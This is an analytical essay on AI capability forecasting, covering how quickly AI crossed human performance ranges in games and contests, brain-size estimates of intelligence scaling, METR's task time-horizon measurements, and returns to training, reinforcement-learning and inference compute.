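The dates are rough. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a program that the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800 without giving a source. It ends with Rybka 1.2, whose rating of 2,902 on the Swedish engine list was higher than any human's. Engines and people have separate rating pools, so Deep Blue's win in 1997 would be an equally reasonable endpoint, and the crossing would then have taken 40 years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses for early Go programs because they didn't play in tournaments. The checkers dates in AI Impacts' *Time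 for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* run from a television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program to a match in which Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. Even if the dates were off by ten years, each crossing would still have taken at least two decades.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures progress in the real-time strategy game only up to high professional level, so crossing the full range would take longer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018) covers a much smaller part of the range. Automated systems for this eye disease started just below expert level and still took around ten years to catch up.

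AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. The task allows five guesses at what a picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried it, and their median score was 81%. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, scored 84.7%. In 2015 another network scored 95.5%, just ahead of the better of two trained annotators, who scored 94.9%. Hardly anyone practises this task, so two annotators are a poor guide to how well the best human could do. If thousands of people trained for it as they do for chess, the top of the human range would probably be higher and AI would probably have taken longer to cross it.

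Language models have since crossed large parts of the human range in months. On Codeforces, GPT-4 was below the 5th percentile in March 2023, and GPT-4o was at about the 11th in May 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, reached the 62nd percentile, and o3, announced three months later, reached the 99.8th. In September 2025, about two and a half years after GPT-4's result, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11.

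AI systems improved at contest mathematics at a similar pace. In spring 2024 GPT-4o solved about one in eight AIME problems, and by September o1 solved three quarters of them. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which about a tenth of contestants reach.

AI usually takes longer to cross the human range in whole jobs than in contests, whose answers a computer can check. In 2017, Alexander gave the example of self-driving cars, which already had quicker reflexes than any human driver but handled ice and animals on the road badly. Averaged across these strengths and weaknesses, their driving ability stayed within the human range for years.

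In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that AI had arguably reached the lower level only with GPT-4o or o1. If AI crosses that range in a few years, it will have taken far longer than overnight, but less than a tenth of the time it took in chess.

### From years to orders of magnitude

How many years AI takes to cross a human range depends on how fast compute grows as well as on how wide the range is. If progress comes only from cheaper hardware, with operations per dollar growing 1.4 times each year, AI takes 27 years to cross a range 4 OOMs wide. At the recent growth of 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year, it takes three. At that recent rate, the time AI took to cross the range in programming contests corresponds to about 3.5 OOMs, so the decades it took in board games don't necessarily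 mean that those ranges are much wider.

Chess looks wider at first, partly because its 49 years of progress include the time programmers spent working out how to write a good chess program. Cheaper hardware alone comes to 7 OOMs over that period, before counting better programs. Stockfish 8 gained about 750 Elo points from ten times the search at low levels. At that rate, the 1,850 points between a median player and Carlsen take only about 2.5 OOMs of compute per move. At the rate Grace used for chess programs, 30 to 60 points per doubling, they take 9 to 19 OOMs.

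In Go, AI took over 30 years to get from beginner to champion. Yet in the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that AlphaGo Zero gained 1.9 standard deviations when it went from about the thousandth-best human to beyond the best, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt lowers this rate to between 2 and 4, partly because a single run can overstate the gain. Greenblatt also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which first learned by imitating human games, moved through the human range much more slowly.

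A developer with a good method can thus cross the human range with fewer orders of magnitude of compute than the field needed while it was still looking for one. Today's AI developers are somewhere in between, since they have a working method but keep changing it.

### Estimating the width from brain size

People's brains differ in size, which allows an estimate that doesn't depend on the history of AI at all. Greenblatt takes one SD of brain volume to be about 12%. Since 1.12²⁰ is about 10, a tenfold increase is 20 SDs of volume. The correlation between volume and IQ is about 0.3, so people whose brains are 1 SD larger score 0.3 SDs higher on average, and

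20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ per tenfold increase in volume.

If training compute grows in proportion to brain volume, this is 6 SDs per OOM, five times Greenblatt's usual rate. But volume may be more like a model's parameter count, which usually grows with only the square root of training compute. In that case the rate falls to 3 SDs per OOM. Larger brains might also have more synapses per neuron. If compute rises with volume to the power of 1.5, a 12% larger brain has 19% more compute, which is about 4 SDs per OOM, although Greenblatt gives 5.

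Grace made a similar estimate for chess in 2015, assuming that brain volume has a standard deviation (SD) of 10% and a correlation of one third with intelligence. Doubling brain volume is then an increase of about 7 SDs, which corresponds to roughly 2 SDs of intelligence. This converts to 300 Elo points per doubling, using a figure that the book *Genius in Chess* gives without justification. That is five to ten times Grace's rate for chess programs, though Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 also gained about 300 points per doubling when they searched very little.

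Larger datasets give similar results. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used brain volumes from about 20,000 people aged 44 to 81. The SD of brain volume was 9.5% of the average, and its correlation with general intelligence was 0.276. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, which they think selective reporting had somewhat inflated. Their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies and methods they used.

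| Inputs from | SD of volume | Correlation | SDs of IQ per tenfold volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 12% | 0.30 | 6 |
| Grace | 10% | 0.33 | 8 |
| Cox and colleagues | 9.5% | 0.276 | 7 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, with an SD of 12% | 12% | 0.24 | 5 |

At 3 to 6 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, the 5 SDs from the median person to the best of two million would take only 0.8 to 1.7 OOMs. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, AI would cover that range in 7 to 14 months.

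However, a tenfold increase is far outside the data. With an SD of 12%, the largest and smallest brains among nearly all adults differ by a factor of about two, or 0.3 OOMs. The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if somebody's brain got larger and nothing else changed. As Cox and colleagues note, men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 SDs, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. If volume raised intelligence as much as the correlation suggests, the gap would be nearly 6 IQ points. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other aspects of the brain's structure, function and connectivity compensate for size.

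Greenblatt mentions two other things that could inflate the estimate. Ageing shrinks brains and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations might do the same. The British data are consistent with a role for ageing, since a set of whole-brain measures explained 13.6% of the differences in intelligence among older participants but only 5.4% among middle-aged ones. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes shared with intelligence* reports genes linked to both traits, but such a gene could either raise intelligence by enlarging the brain or affect the two separately.

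### Millidge's puzzle

AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that scaling laws make it hard to explain why people differ so much. Among AI models, a twofold difference in size is small. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 12% more parameters reduces the part of the loss that depends on model size by about 4%. At 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude of compute, doubling a model's compute adds less than 0.4 SDs. Yet people range over 6 SDs or more, from those who struggle with simple puzzles to those who make most of the advances in science.

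Brain volume accounts for only 6 to 9% of the variation in IQ (the square of a correlation between 0.24 and 0.3), so other factors must explain most of it. Millidge suspects harmful mutations, which might make the brain's signals noisier. A little noise would hardly affect how well someone recognises a face, but the errors would add up in a long chain of reasoning. Many small mutations would also produce a bell curve of intelligence. On this account, a brain without harmful mutations would be smarter than anyone who has ever lived. If so, a forecaster who assumes that AI needs as much compute as a brain to match ordinary people is overestimating the requirement.

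Millidge also thinks that, near the human level, a small fall in loss may make many more tasks solvable. Something similar happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when loss on OpenAI's code fell by only 8% while exam results rose by about 1 SD. But Greenblatt's rate comes partly from those exams, so it already includes this effect. Millidge's idea solves the puzzle only if ability rises much more steeply with falling loss at the human level than it did around GPT-4. AI would then also move quickly through the human range, which the mutation explanation doesn't imply.

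Another possibility is that only a small part of the brain does the work that IQ tests measure. If that part were 5% of the brain, doubling it would enlarge the whole brain by only 5%. Alexander similarly compares playing chess to building a calculator out of Minecraft blocks on an expensive gaming computer that can run only Minecraft. The calculator is slow however fast the computer is. Strong chess players may be better at accessing the brain's underlying computing power.

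The brain scans offer little support for this. Cox and colleagues found that intelligence correlates with the volume of many regions, including the insula, the thalamus and several parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. In *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025), Millidge argues that talents are also too specific for brain regions to explain. Some people are good at programming but bad at mathematics, and it is hard to believe that the brain has a region for programming. Brain-wide properties such as volume or neuron count don't explain such specific talents either, because they should make a person better or worse at everything.

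Confounding could explain much of the conflict between the estimates from brain size and from AI models. If brain volume itself causes only a third of its correlation with IQ, the brain-size estimate drops to between 1 and 2 SDs per OOM, about what Greenblatt got from exams. Mutations and differences in connectivity could then account for most of the variation among people. Nobody has measured how much of the correlation volume causes. Greenblatt gives the brain-size estimate little weight for now but expects AI's gains per OOM to move towards it once AI is well beyond the human level. Greenblatt's reason for expecting this requires most of the correlation to come from size itself, which the comparison between men and women gives reason to doubt.

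## Time horizon: how task length grows with compute

Ranks and IQ points give little idea of what work an AI system could take over. Time horizon is more useful because it measures ability in working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, the nonprofit that developed the measure, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

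### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering and machine learning. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

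Skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

Each AI agent, meaning a model plus software that lets it run commands and use tools, then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve for each model:

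p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The fitted curve has β = 1 and crosses 50% at one hour, which is the model's horizon.

METR uses the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The index infers difficulty from how well AI models do, whereas METR bases it on how long people take, so a time horizon is measured in hours rather than arbitrary points.

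By this method, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (April 2025) a horizon of 110 minutes. The best horizon doubled every 207 days on average (interval: 166 to 240 days). Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR began to label measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older pace.

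### From compute to task length

The exponent of 0.454 in the first section comes from Whitfill and colleagues. They start by assuming that a model's horizon T depends only on its effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that A improves as labs put more compute into experiments. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute for research and development grew at a steady percentage rate, and so did the horizon of its models. With steady growth in experiments, A grows steadily too, which gives two straight lines against time t:

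log T = a + g × t

log(A × C) = b + m × t.

Eliminating t gives

log T = constant + (g/m) × log(A × C),

which is a power law with the exponent γ = g/m.

Any two quantities that grow at steady rates will fit a power law, even if neither affects the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For Llama they measured horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and for Qwen they inferred task lengths from benchmark scores. If the power law is right, the logarithm of task length should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that compute could explain (R² = 0.906).

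The largest models, however, gained less than the slope predicts. One explanation is that Meta trained its models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little data for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss to replace each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. R² rose to 0.949. They still don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from two model families and some of the shortfall remained.

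With an exponent of 0.454, the horizon doubles every seven months only if effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew about 4-fold a year, better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of about 3.4, close to the 3.5 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated.

Raw compute appears to increase task length by more than the 2.8-fold this exponent implies. The time horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's research compute grew at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute went with roughly ten times the task length. On this theory, extra compute also lets researchers run experiments that improve the algorithms. A forecaster who applies the tenfold rate to effective compute would count the better algorithms twice.

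A rougher estimate divides the recent growth in task length by the growth in effective compute. Task length is growing by one OOM a year, and effective compute by about 1.4 OOMs a year according to the table in the first section. Each OOM of compute therefore adds 0.72 OOMs of task length, which is a factor of about five. These are the estimates so far:

| Basis | Task length per OOM of effective compute | One-hour horizon after three OOMs |
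|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, 1.4 OOMs a year | 2.3 times | about 13 hours |
| Whitfill and colleagues' exponent | 2.8 times | about 23 hours |
| Ho and colleagues' capability score | 4.2 times | about 70 hours |
| 3.6-month doubling, 1.4 OOMs a year | 5.2 times | about 140 hours |

The fivefold figure depends on the assumption that effective compute still grows by 1.4 OOMs a year. If the exponent is instead still 0.454, effective compute must now be growing about 160-fold a year. The trend in task length is consistent with either. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that growth in effective compute has sped up at least somewhat. But labs have also scaled up reinforcement learning from a small base, which can bring large gains with only a small increase in total training compute, as it did for o3 in programming contests.

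Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the resulting fit, difficulty is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An exponent fitted to models that were crossing the flat range would be too high for longer tasks. This can't explain the recent acceleration, though, because o3 was already well past that range in April 2025.

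### Forecasts under slower compute growth

If the theory is right, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon, so a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

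The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, after growth has slowed. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% milestone comes 2.3 doublings after the 50% one. Those doublings take 16 months at the old pace but 32 months if compute growth halves.

The most debatable assumption is that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up AI research without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding labour changes little if labour and compute slow down together. But if AI systems do more of the research while growth in the supply of chips slows, labour keeps growing and the delay shrinks.

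It is too early to test the forecast of a slowdown, but the trend it started from has turned out to be too slow. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes would have given 12 hours by November 2026, less than half of the 27 hours METR reported. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated to one-month tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach one month around September 2027. The 80% horizon would follow in the spring of 2028 if it stayed at a fifth of the 50% horizon. Both dates come before or near the start of OpenAI's projected slowdown, so most of the delay for these two milestones would disappear, though the slowdown could still delay year-long tasks.

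The acceleration is also a problem for the theory. The growth rate of task length has roughly doubled, so under the theory the growth rate of compute should have doubled too. Yet Kaplan attributes recent progress mostly to better algorithms. AI itself may also have contributed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a November METR study which found that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If so, the assumption about labour is already failing.

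The boost from reinforcement learning may still prove temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's first expansion of its task suite, estimated growth at about 10 times a year, up from roughly 3 times before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Cotra, who now works at METR, appears to have made a forecast less accurate by revising it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's 27 hours is close to the original median.

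The February and November figures are not directly comparable because METR changed the tasks in between. If 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November were on the same scale, the doubling time would be nearly eight months, whereas METR estimates 3.6 months. The new tasks are probably harder for their length, which would lower every model's measured horizon. The February figure was also very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Any date projected from the 27-hour figure, including September 2027 above, depends on which tasks METR uses.

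### Long tasks as chains of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple reason why task length can grow so fast when accuracy improves only a little. As in the earlier example of a 20-step task, a single error ruins the result. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the 50% horizon in steps:

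n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

The horizon is 69 steps when p = 99% and 693 steps when p = 99.9%. When p is close to 1, the formula is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long, even if accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

To produce Whitfill and colleagues' exponent, the error rate per step would have to fall by a factor of 2.8 with each OOM of effective compute. Here is how that looks for a model that starts at 90%:

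| OOMs gained | Accuracy per step | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 7 |
| 1 | 96.5% | 19 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 56 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 159 |

The first OOM adds 6.5 percentage points of accuracy and the third adds less than one, but each nearly triples the horizon. Someone looking only at accuracy would think progress had almost stopped.

Prediction loss improves far more slowly than this. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, removing two thirds of the reducible loss takes three OOMs of compute, while one OOM has to remove about two thirds of the step errors. If step errors fell only as fast as reducible loss, a model with ten times the compute could complete tasks only 1.4 times as long. We therefore cannot derive a time horizon from a loss curve by treating each token as a step.

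Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a series of those words, and the model had to keep a running total of the numbers. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first step.

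However, accuracy fell as the task went on, and it was lower when the researchers put more errors into the record of earlier steps. Mistakes in a model's earlier work apparently make it more likely to make new ones. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that it has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, as measured in human time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

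p = 2^(−t/h),

so an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, which makes it 3.1 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter. On METR's curve, a factor of five requires β = 0.86, which gives these chances of success:

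| Task length | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the horizon | 93% | 88% |
| a fifth of the horizon | 87% | 80% |
| the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 23% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 12% |

Real agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies and succeed more often on long ones. A major reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If bad luck along the way were the main cause of failure, it would succeed about half the time on nearly all of these tasks.

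Agents can also repair their mistakes, which the simple formula rules out. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but later fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its horizon is then about 693 steps instead of 69, even though its first-try error rate hasn't changed. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of this in a sample of failed attempts. Repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, but in only 2 of 32 by o1. So better error recovery probably accounts for some of the growth in task length, and an exponent for task length doesn't directly measure how fast the error rate falls.

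### Whose hours, and which tasks

How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's professionals came to each task with little background, as a new hire or a freelancer would. In a small experiment with code changes from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for METR's new tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours of work for someone who knew the code well.

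The human times have other weaknesses. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR ignores the failures when it calculates a task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

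The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that changes all task lengths by the same factor shifts every horizon by that factor, but doesn't change the growth rate or the exponent that links task length to compute. The exponent is therefore better supported than any particular horizon. Both the growth rate and the exponent could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look too short and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

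The time horizon also depends heavily on the reliability required. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours if the earlier fivefold ratio between the two still holds. At 99%, METR's curve gives about 8 minutes and Ord's model gives 23 minutes. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. To do so, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

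Horizons also vary between fields. METR has found similar exponential growth outside software, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Even within software, automatic marking can be too generous. In an experiment described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code by AI agents that passed the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

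Tasks that need judgement show a larger gap. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are reasons not to apply a time horizon from programming to research as a whole, though neither is itself a time horizon.

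Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons on METR's scale. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes).

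These ratios compare internal data with converted figures, not METR's measurements, so the conversion could account for part of the gap. Using the 80% horizon also widens the gap. Naam lists the objection that some requests at a company are impossible because a file is missing or the instructions are unclear. Suppose one task in six is impossible whatever its length, and a model otherwise follows METR's curve with β = 0.86. Its 50% horizon falls by 38%, but its 80% horizon falls to an eighth of its previous length, because to succeed on 80% of all tasks it can fail only 4% of the possible ones. Naam's comparison is good evidence that people can't yet hand over hours of ordinary work and rely on the result, but weaker evidence about how much ability the models gained from more compute.

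### When tasks get very long

METR's earlier task suite had only 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. For many of the longest tasks, METR had only estimates of how long people take, because paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive.

It is also unclear what counts as one long task. METR doesn't treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra points out that much long work can also be partly divided. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a software project that would take one person a year is normally a collection of smaller jobs. If such projects split cleanly, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size,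 with some agents managing others.

Cotra doubts that dividing a project into pieces will work completely, since the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would take. A project that takes one person a year but a team two months would then count as a two-month task. METR has also looked at measures that account for how much an agent spends.

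A bigger problem arises if AI becomes better than skilled people at tasks of every length. A horizon defined as the longest task at which AI still matches people would then be infinite. METR's 50% horizon might stay finite, because such a system could still fail at half of the hardest problems, but it would no longer show where people have the advantage. Kinniment and colleagues found that models already match or beat the people they tested on most of METR's coding and optimization tasks.

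A power law gives a finite task length for any finite amount of compute, so it can't describe the approach to an infinite horizon. If developers can build a system with an infinite horizon using finite compute, the curve has to bend upwards before that point. Error repair could cause this. With one error per hundred steps, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors has a horizon of about 700 steps, and one that repairs 99% has a horizon of about 7,000. An agent that repaired all of them would have an infinite horizon, even though it still made as many errors. A second agent that also repaired every error but worked ten times as fast would have the same horizon.

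## What longer thinking buys: returns to inference compute

A model's time horizon depends on how much inference compute the tester lets it use. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 without retraining. This sevenfold gain from a 20-fold larger budget is equivalent to about 4.5 times per tenfold increase. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a smaller gain of 2.8 times per tenfold increase in effective training compute, although the tasks and the required reliability were different.

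### Ways to spend more compute on a task

The simplest way for a model to use more compute is to write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. An agent can also take more steps, test its work and fix what fails. A developer can instead have the model make many separate attempts and then pick one, or have several agents work on different parts of the task at once. A single long attempt lets the model build on its earlier work, whereas separate attempts give it fresh starts but require someone who can recognise the best answer.

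*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt at a task with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Splitting the tokens this way raised the share of solved tasks from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it fell for three of the newest models. This scoring rule favors separate attempts, because a user with ten different answers and no way to check them doesn't know which one is right.

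Researchers usually plot the score against the logarithm of tokens or cost, because the result is then often close to a straight line. To see why, suppose a model can attempt each task repeatedly, and its chance of success per attempt is 10% on one task, 1% on another and 0.1% on a third. It needs about 7, 69 and 693 attempts, respectively, for an even chance of solving each. If a test has similar numbers of tasks at each of these levels of difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved tasks. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%, so it is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

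Larger token budgets similarly bring longer tasks within reach. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the budget were the only limit, ten times the tokens would therefore make the horizon at least ten times as long. The actual gain was 4.5 times, so agents also fail many long tasks for lack of ability.

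### Jones's Hex experiments

The cleanest measurements of how training and inference compute substitute for each other come from Hex, a board game where two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Learning to play on small boards takes little compute, so Jones could try networks of many sizes and take the best program at each compute budget.

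On every board, the best rating stayed near that of random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of 95%, and a 150-point lead, from doubling the compute, gives 70%. Each step up in board size took about seven times as much compute to master, but ratings rose at the same rate. Someone could therefore predict the results on a large board from experiments on small ones, which take much less compute.

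Jones then varied how much the trained programs searched before each move. A program trained with ten times as much compute as another could match its play with about one-fifteenth of the search compute (about 1.2 OOMs less).

Whether more training or more search uses less compute depends on how many games the program will play, because training is done once but search is repeated in every game. At Jones's rate, training with ten times the compute saves compute overall only if the developer would otherwise use at least about ten times the original training compute on search.

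The same rate might not hold for language models. A Hex program can simulate future moves exactly because it has the rules and can check who has won. A language model working on a research problem often can't check whether a line of reasoning is making progress.

### Ord's comparison with reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compares two charts OpenAI published of o1's results on the AIME mathematics contest. By his reading, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

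The slope for inference was about the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The slope for reinforcement learning also fits a later chart, in which scores rose from 26% to 88% over four OOMs, first with o1 and then with o3. In OpenAI's comparison of the two finished models, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to get the same score. Since o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in this training had about the same effect as a threefold increase in thinking.

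That was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once a lab uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that there might be another jump or two in reasoning ability before further gains from reinforcement learning required large increases in total training compute, and that most later gains from this method would have to come from longer thinking.

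Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the figure of 10,000. The figure comes from a few points on charts, and most of the evidence concerns one company's early methods. In another experiment, a better reinforcement-learning algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the 10,000 would become 100, the same as for inference. The experiment shows that the figure depends on the algorithm, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that labs have achieved this improvement.

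### How much thinking replaces pretraining

Each GPT generation improved on the last with a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Citing Jones and an analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, Ord estimated that a similar improvement takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Combined with the earlier comparison, this implies that the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

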